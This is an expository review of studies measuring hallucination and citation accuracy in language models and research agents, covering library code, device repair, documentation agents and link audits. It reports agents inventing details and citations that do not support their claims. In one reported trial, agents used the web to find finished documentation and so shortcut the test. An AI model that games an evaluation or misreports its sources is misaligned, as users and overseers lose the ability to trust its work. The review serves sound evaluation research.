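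In another case, a model cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for the advice to treat struggle as part of learning and to help students with questions such as "Can you draw a diagram?" The book contains the general advice but not the sample questions, so the judge failed the claim. Following the advice would do a teacher no harm, whereas an invented line in a configuration file would fail the same check and leave the scanner still not working.

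The judge also makes mistakes in the model's favour. It accepted a claim that an American trademark decision had set out a general rule about puns in brand names, but a human checker found no such rule in the decision. The checker reviewed 100 of the judge's legal verdicts and agreed with it on references in 94% of cases and on content in 86%. For research papers, the judge's agreement on content was 87.9%, compared with 84.9% for a rival judge that used OpenAI's web search and cost about three times as much.

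Errors on this scale can move the results by several points. If the judge wrongly failed 12% of supported claims and wrongly passed 12% of unsupported ones, a measured rate of 30% would correspond to a true rate of about 24%, and a measured rate of 84% to about 95%. Search would then have helped Opus with research papers more than the published figures suggest. The correction would be different if the judge's mistakes were mostly in one direction, so this example is only a guide to how much the errors could matter.

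The method could also lower the rate because the judge skips claims without a citation and does not count a claim as hallucinated when a technical problem prevents it from opening the source.

The hallucination rate also depends on how difficult the test is. Models score far better on LongFact and FActScore, two older tests that also break long answers into claims, than on HALLUHARD. Without search, GPT-5-thinking, a model released in August 2025, had rates of 1.1% and 1.4% on the two parts of LongFact and 3.7% on FActScore, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. The same model averaged 64.8% without search in *HALLUHARD*. With search, its rates were 0.7% and 0.8% on LongFact and 1.0% on FActScore, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

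Obscure subject matter may explain some of this gap, but the tests also grade claims differently. LongFact's questions cover well-documented topics, and a claim passes if any search results support it. In *HALLUHARD*, the model must name a source, and the judge checks the claim against that source. The *HALLUHARD* rates are therefore too harsh for users who only want a correct answer, but anyone who plans to rely on the citations would find the LongFact rates too lenient.

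### A test without search

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests how accurately models answer factual questions without looking anything up, and whether they abstain rather than give a wrong answer. Researchers at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, derived its 6,000 questions on 42 economically important topics from academic and industry sources. The main score runs from −100 to 100. It rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals, so a model with as many right answers as wrong ones scores zero.

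The test also has a hallucination rate. Of the questions that the model did not answer correctly, this is the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or answering in part, so a rate of 80% does not mean that 80% of the model's answers were wrong.

The SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues reported for o4-mini and GPT-5-mini show how much an error rate depends on its denominator. The same answers give three error rates for each model.

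| Wrong answers as a share of | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 77% | 21% |
| Questions not answered correctly, as in AA-Omniscience | 97% | 25% |
| Answers given | 79% | 57% |

GPT-5-mini looks reliable in the first two rows because it usually abstained, but when it answered, it was wrong more often than right. *HALLUHARD*'s per-claim rates resemble the last row, because the judge skips expressions of uncertainty and grades only what the model asserts. A model that abstains more can therefore lower its AA-Omniscience rate without changing its *HALLUHARD* rate, unless the claims it drops are the doubtful ones.

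In the AA-Omniscience results, too, the most accurate models were not the most likely to abstain. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, while Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. On a later, undated results page from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy, at 57%, and a version of Grok 4.20 has the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

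On another undated results page from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate is 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Of the questions it failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to only about one in a hundred and mostly abstained on the rest. It would therefore seldom mislead the owner of an obsolete scanner, but models of that size contain little specialised knowledge, so it would seldom help him either. The same tendency to abstain could be useful with a search tool, provided that the model answered when it found the right page.

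These figures do not form a trend. In August 2026, the company upgraded the models that grade its wider set of tests and reported slightly higher scores as a result (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The test has also changed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists version 1.1, so a difference between an old score and a new one may come from the test rather than the model.

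## Experiments on software and repair instructions

The judge in *HALLUHARD* graded programming answers without running any code. Following the instructions is a stricter test, because running a program shows whether it gives the expected output, and an experienced technician can say whether a repair would work. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 come closer to this, but only one, on errors in the use of software libraries, involved searching the live web. In two others the researchers supplied the documents, in another the agents read software repositories offline, and the device repair study describes no search tool.

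Researchers began testing AI answers to software questions in the early years of ChatGPT. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir et al., 2024) examined ChatGPT's answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. Later researchers cite it as evidence that a technical answer can be convincing and wrong. Spracklen and colleagues studied software packages that AI models made up. More recent work also covers smaller errors, such as a real function with a wrong option.

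### Less common libraries

A software library is a collection of ready-made functions that programs can import. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether documentation helps models use libraries that rarely appear in their training data. It used four Python libraries: Polars, Ibis and GeoPandas, which handle data, and Ivy, which gives several machine-learning libraries a common set of functions. Fewer than 100,000 Python files on the code-sharing site GitHub import each one, compared with more than five million for Pandas.

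None of the four libraries is as obscure as an old scanner. The researchers accepted only libraries with well-organised documentation and code examples for more than 100 functions, so the results may be too optimistic for software that has only a poor manual and one forum thread.

The test had one task for each of 1,017 functions. Each task gave the model the opening lines of a short program and its expected output, and the model had to write the missing call. In one task, the program defined the lists [1, 2, 3] and [4, 5, 6] and the expected output was [5, 7, 9], so the model had to write `ivy.add(x, y)`. The researchers ran the completed program and passed it only if the output matched.

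The documentation came from a database with one document per function, each containing a description, a list of parameters (the values the function accepts) and a code example. BM25, a standard search method, ranked the documents by the words they shared with the task, giving rare words more weight, and the model received the top five. The documents raised success rates for the four libraries by 83% to 220%, averaged over GPT-4o-mini and three open-weight coding models.

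| Library | Success without documents | Success with five documents | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polars | 18% | 59% | 220% |
| Ibis | 19% | 57% | 195% |
| GeoPandas | 22% | 63% | 189% |
| Ivy | 41% | 76% | 83% |
| Pandas (for comparison) | 56% | 80% | 42% |

(The GeoPandas figure without documents and the Ivy figure with them follow from the reported gains.)

The relative gains differ mostly because the starting points differ. The gain was 34 to 41 percentage points for all four of the less common libraries. Even with documents, the models failed on roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the tasks.

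These figures are an upper limit, because each document contained the example from which the researchers had made the task, so a model that received the right document could copy the missing line. For 133 Ivy functions with several examples, Chen and colleagues therefore supplied the right document with a different example. Success averaged 74%, compared with 46% without documents, and rose to 81% when they deleted the example.

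The models had been copying details that did not fit. In one task the correct line was `ivy.conv1d_transpose(x,filters,2,'SAME')`, but the documentation's example of the function used the option `'VALID'`. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters chose the right function and the right number, 2, but kept `'VALID'`. It also passed the number by name, which the function does not allow. With four more examples, two for each option, it wrote the line correctly. A check that only looked for `'VALID'` in the documentation would have found it there and missed the error.

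Models also added details of their own. A task for Polars required `s.rolling_quantile(quantile=0.33,window_size=3)`. A DeepSeek model, which had the right document in its prompt, wrote both arguments correctly and added a third, `min_periods=1`. Chen and colleagues classify the addition as a hallucination. It resembles the `legacy_wake=on` line in the scanner answer.

### Incomplete and misleading documentation

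The code example was the most useful part of a document when it matched the task. Without examples, the success rate of the larger Qwen model fell from 66–82%, depending on the library, to 22–39%. Much of this drop came from search failures, as none of the three search methods ranked the right document in the top five for more than a third of the tasks once the examples were removed. When the researchers supplied the right document themselves, removing the example lowered success less, from 79–90% to 56–84%.

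Removing the description made little difference in most cases, and removing the parameter list slightly helped the larger Qwen model. These results may not hold for repair manuals, which often explain a procedure in words and have no worked example to copy.

Chen and colleagues also tested false information in the documents. When they added a nonexistent parameter, the models' success rates fell by only 2% to 6% in relative terms, probably because the code examples did not use the parameter and so showed the models that they could ignore it. A false name in the code example did more damage on the less common libraries. When the researchers added `func_` to the start of the function's name in the example, GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell by 37% on those libraries but by only 1% on Pandas. A model can apparently correct a bad page about a library it knows well, but on a niche subject it has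 less knowledge to correct the page with, so it is more likely to repeat the mistake.

Documents for similar functions also caused errors. For a task that needed the Polars function `starts_with`, the search also returned the document for `ends_with`, and the larger Qwen model chose `ends_with`. It solved the task when it saw only the right document. Most failures in which the search had found the right document came from choosing the wrong function. For about 4% of tasks, the model succeeded without documents but failed when given five.

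Because users seldom supply half a program and its exact output, the researchers also had GPT-4o describe each Polars task in ordinary language and asked the models to write the whole program. The search found the right document for only 31% of these requests, even though the database contained every document needed. Average success rose from 21% without documents to 43% with them, so more than half of the programs were still wrong. All four models are small by current standards, and newer ones would probably do better on the same tasks.

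### Searching for current documentation

Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, studied libraries that are difficult mainly because they keep changing. Programmers use LangChain, AutoGen and similar frameworks to build applications on top of language models, and the frameworks' developers often rename or move components. These frameworks are popular, but they pose a similar problem to niche topics for a model trained on older code, because its training data may contain few examples of the current instructions.

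In the paper's opening example, GPT-5.2 wrote about 60 lines of code for a program that answers questions about a PDF. It chose suitable components, but three of its import lines did not work with the current version of LangChain. One imported `PyPDFLoader` from `langchain.document_loaders`, although recent versions keep it in `langchain_community.document_loaders`. A programmer who ran this outdated line would get an error, as they would if the component had never existed.

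The researchers first had models including Mistral and DeepSeek write 100 Python files for tasks taken from real projects. Two people checked the import lines and found 228 errors across 84 of the files. The most common error, with 93 cases, was importing a real component from the wrong place. Another 79 errors were missing imports, 17 were outdated imports and 11 were harmless unused imports. Only 28 errors, in 25 of the files, involved a library, module or class that does not exist. One of these was `from openai import OpenAIGym`, which tries to import a nonexistent component from a real library.

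Counting only invented packages would therefore miss most import errors that stop a program. Majdoub and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate that automatic tools cannot resolve 4.6% of the libraries in generated code, because the name in the import line does not match an installable package. Such a mismatch does not show that the library is invented.

They then built a system that lists the libraries a task needs, searches for their documentation with DuckDuckGo, and extracts import lines and short code examples from the pages. A model uses these to write the program. The system compiles the code, installs missing packages, compares the result with the documentation, and sends errors back to the model for another attempt. As a baseline, the same models wrote code directly from the task description, without search or checks. Each model did 300 tasks in each condition.

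| Model | Correct files, direct | Correct files, system | Library errors, direct | Library errors, system | Invented libraries, direct | Invented libraries, system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81% | 85% | 168 | 104 | 28 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71% | 83% | 196 | 114 | 31 | 13 |
| Qwen3 | 67% | 82% | 212 | 122 | 37 | 18 |
| Mistral | 64% | 78% | 302 | 137 | 20 | 13 |
| Llama 3 | 61% | 77% | 339 | 176 | 48 | 21 |

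Across the five models, library errors fell by 46% and invented libraries by 54%. The remaining 76 invented libraries appeared even though the system had searched for documentation, prompted the model to follow it and checked the result. Some errors persisted because the pages the system found did not cover the relevant function, which is also usual with niche subjects.

In this study, a file is "correct" if it compiles and meets the library requirements. Compiling a Python program does not run it, and the researchers did not test whether each program did its job. For DeepSeek-V3, the reported correctness rates match the share of files without a library error. The success rates in the table are therefore based on an easier test than those of Chen and colleagues, who compared the output.

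To measure what the search contributed, the researchers removed one part of the system at a time, using DeepSeek-V3. Without documentation retrieval, the number of library errors rose from 114 to 177 and the share of correct files fell from 83% to 75%. Removing any other part made less difference. Because the parts depend on one another, this doesn't show that retrieval caused most of the improvement. The final check, for example, compares the code with the retrieved documentation, so removing retrieval weakens that check as well. Because of such overlaps, the errors added by removing each of the four parts in turn total 166, twice the 82 that the full system had eliminated.

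The package installer is a limited safeguard against invented packages. It fails if a name isn't on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. But a package with a plausible name may still be the wrong one, and a real package may lack the function the program calls.

### Device repair

Repair advice is harder to test, because someone would have to give a phone the same fault and then try to fix it. Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) instead compared models' advice with solutions written by technicians in *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions*. They took 991 questions from Reddit forums (350 on data recovery, 335 on phones and 306 on computers). They ranked posts by comments and votes before choosing among them, which may have favoured common faults over obscure ones that attract a single reply.

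Three technicians, one for each field and each with more than ten years' experience, wrote the solutions and could consult the five most popular Reddit comments. Three other technicians checked the solutions and revised 31. The researchers then gave the questions to three proprietary models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6) and three open-weight ones (DeepSeek 3.2, Qwen 3.6 and Llama 4 Maverick). They instructed the models to answer in one concise paragraph that combined diagnosis and repair.

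GPT-5.4 mini, not the technicians, graded the models' answers. It gave each whole answer a score from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness and practicality, and marked it safe or unsafe. The study therefore doesn't show how often steps were wrong or missing, and only its safety scores give a frequency. The grading may also have favoured GPT-5.4, which came first overall, because the same company made both models.

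Phone repair was the hardest field. Weighted by the number of questions, the published category scores for correctness in English average 3.3 for GPT-5.4 and 2.3 for Llama 4 Maverick, with the other models in between. A score of 3 means that an answer is partially accurate but misses important technical points. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.4 for completeness on the same questions.

The judge saw the technician's solution when it graded correctness but not when it graded completeness. The difference of about a point may show how much better an answer looks to a reader who has no expert solution to compare it with. The owner of a broken phone usually has none. But the two scales also measure different things, which may explain some of the difference.

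The judge rated 88% of GPT-5.4's English answers about computers safe, but it rated more than three-quarters of the answers about phones from each of Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 unsafe. An unsafe rating does not necessarily mean that the answer told users to do something dangerous. When the researchers read Claude's errors, they found mostly insufficient warnings, for instance about batteries and liquid damage, and a single concise paragraph leaves little room for warnings. The judge also had no expert solution to consult on safety.

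Some of the most serious errors involved real steps in the wrong order. In answers about data recovery, GPT-5.4 sometimes recommended a disk repair utility before telling the user to copy the drive. Both steps exist and work as described, so checking for invented steps would not catch the error. But trying to repair a failing drive can destroy data that copying it first would have saved.

Models also gave generic or incomplete advice on problems where the manufacturer controls the information. One question was about an iPhone 12 mini whose face recognition had failed after a battery replacement. Rahman and colleagues point out that such repairs depend on Apple's own tools, calibration procedures and documentation. Web search might not help much here, since the missing instructions may not be public. It would be better for a model to decline to answer, or to refer the user to someone with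 the tools, than to invent a plausible procedure.

Each model answered only once. A technician would normally ask for a measurement or a photo and adjust the diagnosis, so the results apply to initial advice and not to a whole repair conversation.

### How an invented function gets into a correct answer

Kou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating API Documentation from Crowdsourced Knowledge*, tested their system, AutoDoc, which retrieves posts from a stored copy of Stack Overflow and has GPT-4o turn them into a reference page. The test covered 48 programming components from Java, Android, Kotlin and TensorFlow. Two of the researchers checked every statement against sources on the web and found 96.2% correct and 38 wrong. Of those 38, five repeated an error in a post, 14 misrepresented a correct post, and 19 had no source in any retrieved post.

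One of these 19 concerned `LinkedList`, a standard Java component that stores items in a sequence. AutoDoc's page described `delete()` as removing the last element. Java's `LinkedList` has no method of that name, and no retrieved post mentioned one.

AutoDoc's design explains how this could happen. It looks for seven kinds of information about each component, such as its function, speed and alternatives. GPT-4o reads the posts one at a time and can reply "No such knowledge" if one contains nothing relevant. A separate check then compares each extracted statement with the post it came from. Finally, GPT-4o combines the statements that pass into a page, with instructions to create a section for each of the seven kinds.

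When the search finds nothing for a section, GPT-4o fills the section from memory. Kou and colleagues give `delete()` as an example. The model could abstain while reading the posts, but the final instruction called for a complete page. The check against the posts came before this step, so it could not catch anything GPT-4o added while writing the page.

A deep research agent that must write a report with fixed headings could go wrong in the same way. The risk should be greater for subjects with fewer sources, and AutoDoc's results fit this. Its statements were 99.1% correct for the most widely used components, 96.3% for the middle group and 91.1% for the least used. Pages for the least used components averaged only 14 statements, compared with 23 for the most used, yet they contained about 20 of the 38 errors.

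### When the evidence is available but unread

The posts AutoDoc retrieved did not contain the missing detail. Agents can also invent a detail when the answer is in a file they have not opened. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that update the documentation of open-source software. Each agent received a copy of the project and either a code change or a report of missing documentation. It then had to decide whether the documentation needed an update and, if so, write one. The agents worked from the project's files without internet access, so they did no web research, and they were not answering a user's question.

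The researchers audited 1,267 of the agents' submissions and the trajectory behind each. In 420 of them (33.1%), the agent found related material but stopped before reaching the evidence that settled the point, such as the code or a test, and completed the explanation with a plausible assumption. A submission could have several causes of failure. The percentage is of submissions, not claims, so it does not mean that a third of what the agents wrote was invented.

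The audit found fabricated content, such as a nonexistent class or command option, in 6.1% of submissions, far fewer than the 36.6% with technical inaccuracies about real features. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is not always clear. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that version 4 of Helm, a tool for managing software on server clusters, uses a method called Server-Side Apply by default when installing or upgrading software. This is the default for new installations, but software first installed with Helm 3 keeps the old method after an upgrade unless the user switches. The agent explained the distinction later, but a reader who stopped at the opening statement would have the wrong default for software installed with Helm 3.

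The agents also wrote updates when none were needed. Of the 35 cases in the main test that needed no update, GPT-5.5 wrote one in 25 and Claude Opus 4.8 in five. Opus missed more of the updates that were needed, 17 of 82 compared with three for GPT-5.5. Two of the researchers work for Promptless, a company that sells documentation agents, which is a potential conflict of interest in a comparison of such agents.

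Internet access probably would not have prevented most of the failures. The researchers reviewed 683 runs on tasks where no agent had produced an acceptable update, and found only ten in which the agent had tried to fetch outside evidence that it needed and did not have. They had blocked the web because agents in 26 of 85 runs in an earlier trial had used it to find the finished documentation.

Longer runs were not clearly better. The researchers found no clear relationship between the length of a run and the cause of its failure, and the agents did not work harder on more difficult tasks. An agent can stop investigating early and still produce a long run by spending the rest of it revising and expanding an incomplete account.

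## Audits of citations: whether pages exist and support the claims

Software can check whether a cited page exists by requesting it, but a person or a language model has to read the page to check whether it supports the claim. In *HALLUHARD*, search eliminated most nonexistent sources but left many claims without support. Larger audits of research answers have also found that links usually work but the linked pages often do not contain the claim.

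### Dead links and invented addresses

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested more than 190,000 web addresses. Their software requested each page and counted the address as dead if the server returned an error or did not respond. They made an exception for error 403, which websites often send to block automated visitors. The software then looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the researchers classed the address as stale, meaning a real page had gone offline. If not, they classed it as hallucinated, since it had probably never existed.

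Rao and colleagues took the addresses from answers to two sets of questions. DRBench has 100 research questions in Chinese and English on subjects such as finance, science and technology, along with answers other researchers had already collected. Rao and colleagues analysed the answers from two deep research agents and eight simpler search-augmented models, which contained about 23,000 addresses. For the second set, they put the 2,177 questions in ExpertQA, written by experts in 32 fields, to three newer models and collected 168,021 addresses.

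On DRBench, the share of invented addresses ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Google's Gemini research agent. Five of the ten systems show the range (the last column multiplies the number of links by the invented share):

| System | Links per answer | Dead | Invented | Invented links per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 113.1 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 15.0 |
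| OpenAI Deep Research | 41.2 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 16.1 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 17.4 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o with search | 3.9 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.3 |

GPT-4o invented addresses at more than twice the rate of OpenAI's research agent, but it gave so few links that it invented fewer per answer.

Rao and colleagues report that research agents invent a larger share of their links than simpler search models do, 10.7% compared with 4.8%. This result depends almost entirely on Gemini's agent, which supplied 73% of the agents' links and about 91% of their invented ones. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its links, less than the average for search models. Two agents, one on each side of that average, are too few to show that agents in general are worse, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did invent a much larger share of its links as a research agent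 than it did with ordinary search.

The researchers suggest that an agent may combine parts of the web addresses it has retrieved into a plausible new one, and that OpenAI's agent may avoid this by citing only pages it has visited. The researchers could not check either explanation because the companies do not publish how these systems work.

The four OpenAI search models gave no stale links; all their dead links pointed to addresses with no archived copy. A model that copies addresses from search results should occasionally cite a page that has since gone offline, as the Claude models did for about 5% of their links. Rao and colleagues therefore suspect that the OpenAI models wrote some addresses from memory. Each OpenAI model produced only 300 to 400 links, so its rates are uncertain by several percentage points.

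A source may also be real when its address is invented. For example, a model may give the wrong address for a real scanner manual, which a reader could still find by searching for its title. The link test does not distinguish such cases from invented sources.

### Errors in the link test

Rao and colleagues call their rates conservative lower bounds, but their test can either overcount or undercount invented addresses. It can miss them on sites that block automated visitors. When the researchers opened a sample of ambiguous ExpertQA addresses in a real browser, 16% of those that had returned error 403 showed the page and 84% led to a paywall or similar barrier. A barrier shows that the site is running but doesn't prove that the particular page exists, so the test could miss a made-up article on a publisher's site.

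Other errors make the rate too high. The researchers acknowledge that a real page counts as invented if it has gone offline and the Wayback Machine never copied it. A failed connection counts as a dead link, but about half of the failed connections in the browser check were to working sites. Some pages may also have disappeared after a model cited them but before the test.

The study does not measure how these errors balance out, so its figures are better read as estimates than as minimums. The team also released a link-checking tool, which labels these addresses more cautiously as "likely hallucinated". When models used the tool on their own answers, it cut dead links to under 1%.

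The test probably overstates how many citations are invented more for niche questions than for popular ones, because the archive covers the web unevenly. If the forum with the only thread about a scanner had closed and the archive had no copy, a correct citation to that thread would count as invented.

### Reddit among the sources

On ExpertQA, 9.4% of the links from Claude Sonnet 4.5 were dead, compared with 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study does not separate stale links from invented ones. It took the addresses from the source lists that the companies' search tools returned, not from the text of the answers. An outdated search index may therefore explain many of the dead links.

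Reddit accounted for 18.2% of GPT-5.1's 83,736 links, although Rao and colleagues had instructed the models to cite academic or scholarly sources. It accounted for 0.7% of Gemini's links and none of Claude's. The researchers describe all these links as citations, but OpenAI's models often consult more pages than they cite, so Reddit's share of the citations a user would see may have been smaller.

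Reddit restricts rapid automated requests, so the researchers counted every Reddit link as working after checking some by hand. Without the Reddit links, GPT-5.1's dead-link rate rises from 8.5% to 10.4%.

A link to Reddit is not necessarily a bad citation, since the owner of an obsolete scanner may find the only working fix there.

### How working links can hide unsupported claims

The difference between the two tests is easiest to see in a table with one row per claim and one column per source. In the following version of the invented scanner answer, all three links work.

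| Claim | Forum post | Scanner manual | Fax program's documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user got the scanner working on an older release | Cited, supports | – | – |
| The driver reads a certain configuration file | – | Cited, supports | – |
| The file needs the identification number | Supports, not cited | Cited, no support | – |
| The file needs `legacy_wake=on` | – | Cited, no support | Cited, no support |

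All five of this answer's citations pass a link test, but only two (40%) support the claim they accompany. Three of its four claims (75%) have support in at least one of the sources. The misattributed identification number explains part of the difference between these percentages, because it counts as an error only when citations are scored.

In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting and consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers measured working links, relevance and support separately for 14 models. They gave the models web search and asked them to write reports with citations. A program fetched the pages cited for each sentence, and an LLM judge decided whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts in it. A sentence failed the support check if the page contradicted it, did not mention the fact or left the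 judge uncertain.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4's citations all led to working pages, and 94% led to relevant ones, but fewer than half led to pages that supported the claim. Newer models sometimes did worse than older ones at supporting claims. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2.

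The method could make the support scores too low. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all preceding sentences that have no citation of their own. If a model cites once per paragraph, the citation may apply only to the last sentence. The researchers adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they do not report how often its decisions matched human judgments.

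The sample may also be smaller than the 130 questions the paper mentions, perhaps only about thirty per model. The models' success rates in producing a cited report are all multiples of one thirtieth, and several are impossible with 130 questions. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, but the gap between relevance and support is too wide and consistent to be due to chance.

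### More searching and weaker support

Onweller and colleagues also tested two models with limits of 2 to 150 tool calls (uses of the search tools) per report. With 2 calls, the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With 10 calls, the shares fell to 46% and 74%, and with 150, to 17% and 58%. At every limit, more than 92% of the links worked and more than 92% of the cited pages were relevant.

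The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model with many pages in its context confuses their contents. This fits the account of long runs in which a model reads its own notes instead of the original pages. But the experiment did not hold the claims constant. A model may make a few simple claims after two searches, but after 150 it may attempt dates, prices and comparisons that are harder to support. Asking for the same set of facts at every search limit would separate the two explanations.

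Long reports also contain many citation errors. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) counted them in reports by three leading systems. A language model with web access opened each link, checked whether the page was relevant and then checked whether it supported the claim. GPT-5's market analyses contained an average of 11.1 links that did not open, 10.1 links to irrelevant pages and 43.8 citations that did not support the claim. The averages for Open Deep Research, a multi-agent system built on GPT-5, were 11.9, 11.6 and 68.4.

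These are counts per report, not rates, and the study does not give the total number of citations. If three of a claim's five citations fail to support it, that counts as three errors. The counts were lower for reports that gathered information widely than for market analyses. GPT-5's counts for the wide-gathering reports were 4.2, 1.7 and 13.3. In both kinds of report, unsupported claims outnumbered the other two types of error combined.

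### Looking for support in every listed source

*DeepTRACE*, a paper by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, checks each claim in an answer against every source the answer lists, whether or not the answer cites that source for the claim. It uses two tables like the one for the scanner. The first shows which sources each statement cites, and the second shows which sources support it. Comparing the two gives the share of citations that are accurate, and the second table alone shows how many statements have no support in any source. In the paper's example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, so its citation accuracy is 57%. One of its six relevant statements has no support in any listed source.

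The researchers collected answers to 303 questions from public chat and search websites, as they stood on 27 August 2025. Of the questions, 168 were on debated topics, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. The researchers used GPT-5 to judge whether each source supported each statement, which took about 80,000 checks.

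GPT-5's deep research mode did best, with 79.1% of its citations accurate and 12.5% of its relevant statements unsupported. This is still many errors per answer. It wrote an average of 142 statements with 1.4 citations each, so about 41 citations in a typical answer would not support their statement. GPT-5 with ordinary search did much worse, with 31.4% of citations accurate and 58.9% of relevant statements unsupported. (The range of 40% to 80% in the abstract of *DeepTRACE* leaves this result out.)

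You.com and Perplexity also cited more accurately in their deep research modes than in ordinary search. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that support weakens as models search more, because the modes differ in more than the number of searches. A research mode may use a different model, spend longer reading or, like Anthropic's system, add citations in a separate step. You.com's other research product, which listed almost 200 sources per answer, had a citation accuracy of only 39%.

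Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. In the results table, 97.5% of the relevant statements in Perplexity's deep research answers had no support in any listed source, yet 58.0% of its citations were accurate. Based on the table's other averages, a typical answer had about seven relevant statements and six citations, so it would contain three or four accurate citations but only about 0.2 supported relevant statements. Both percentages could be right only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge considered irrelevant, such as introductions. Gemini's citation accuracy is also inconsistent, at 50.3% in the table and 40.3% in the text. The finding that many statements lack support holds across the systems, but the most extreme percentages need confirmation.

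Two people also checked 100 of the support judgments by hand. Their answers had a correlation of 0.62 with GPT-5's, where 1 is perfect agreement. If half of the statements had support and the disagreements were evenly divided, they would have agreed with GPT-5 about 81% of the time. The researchers call the agreement moderate and say they use the results descriptively. GPT-5 was also judging its own answers, which may have favoured the system that came first.

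### Copying exact details from papers

For *PaperAsk*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) entered 840 requests about research papers into the public websites of ChatGPT (using GPT-4o and GPT-5) and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each request had a known correct answer, such as a paper's bibliographic entry or the number of figures in it, and people rather than a language model graded the responses.

In one task, the models received the exact titles of 3, 5 or 10 papers and had to return a complete entry for each. All the papers were free to read on the preprint server arXiv, and the researchers had checked that Google and Bing returned the right paper first. A response failed if any entry was wrong or missing.

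| Papers requested | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| 5 | 18% | 26% | 13% |
| 10 | 98% | 78% | 48% |

The extra chances for error in longer lists explain only part of the increase. If errors were independent, Gemini's failure rates would correspond to about 1% per entry in lists of three and 6% in lists of ten. The models handled each paper less reliably when they had to find several at once.

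The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5 mostly returned fewer entries than requested, so the user could at least see that something was missing. Gemini always returned the full number, but 35% of its ten-paper responses contained made-up arXiv IDs that belonged to other papers. These IDs lead to real pages, so they would pass a link test. Similarly, a wrong part number in a repair guide could mislead a reader by leading to a real page about a different part.

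Another task asked for five details from a single paper, including the last sentence of the introduction and the caption of a table. GPT-5 got at least one detail wrong or left one out in 73% of cases, and Gemini in 91%. The models often returned a sentence from the abstract, which appears in search snippets, instead of one from the introduction. Some captions came from blog posts that paraphrased the paper. When asked about the conference version of a well-known paper, GPT-5 reported four tables and quoted the caption of the fourth, but that version has only three.

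Much of the difficulty came from how the websites gave the models access to the papers. In another task, the models received links to three papers and had to say whether each one supported a claim about it. They failed in 12% to 18% of cases through the websites, but in only 1% to 3% when the researchers supplied the full text directly. GPT-5 also got 88% to 92% of the detail requests right when it worked as an agent that could use its search tools up to ten times, although this took three to five times as long. The models could usually recognise or copy the right detail once they had the text, which is consistent with the explanation that models fill in details when they have read only part of a paper.

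### More recent models

Later audits include models from 2026 and suggest that research agents now invent few sources but still cite real ones that do not support their claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,863 citations by agents working on unsolved biomedical questions. About 35 (0.7%) had invented identifiers. The audit then checked 4,649 real citations for support and found that about 740 (15.9%) did not support the claim. The judge was GLM-5.1, which was also one of the models under test and had produced most of the invented identifiers. It read only titles and abstracts, so it may have rejected some claims that the full papers support.

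*BizSage* (2026) found a similar pattern in business research. Its own agent had no invented citations among 894 entries, and two competing agents had five and two. But about 40% of the real papers that one competitor cited came from unrelated fields, so irrelevant sources were a bigger problem for that competitor than invented citations. Because the developers were comparing their own product with others, its favourable result needs independent confirmation.

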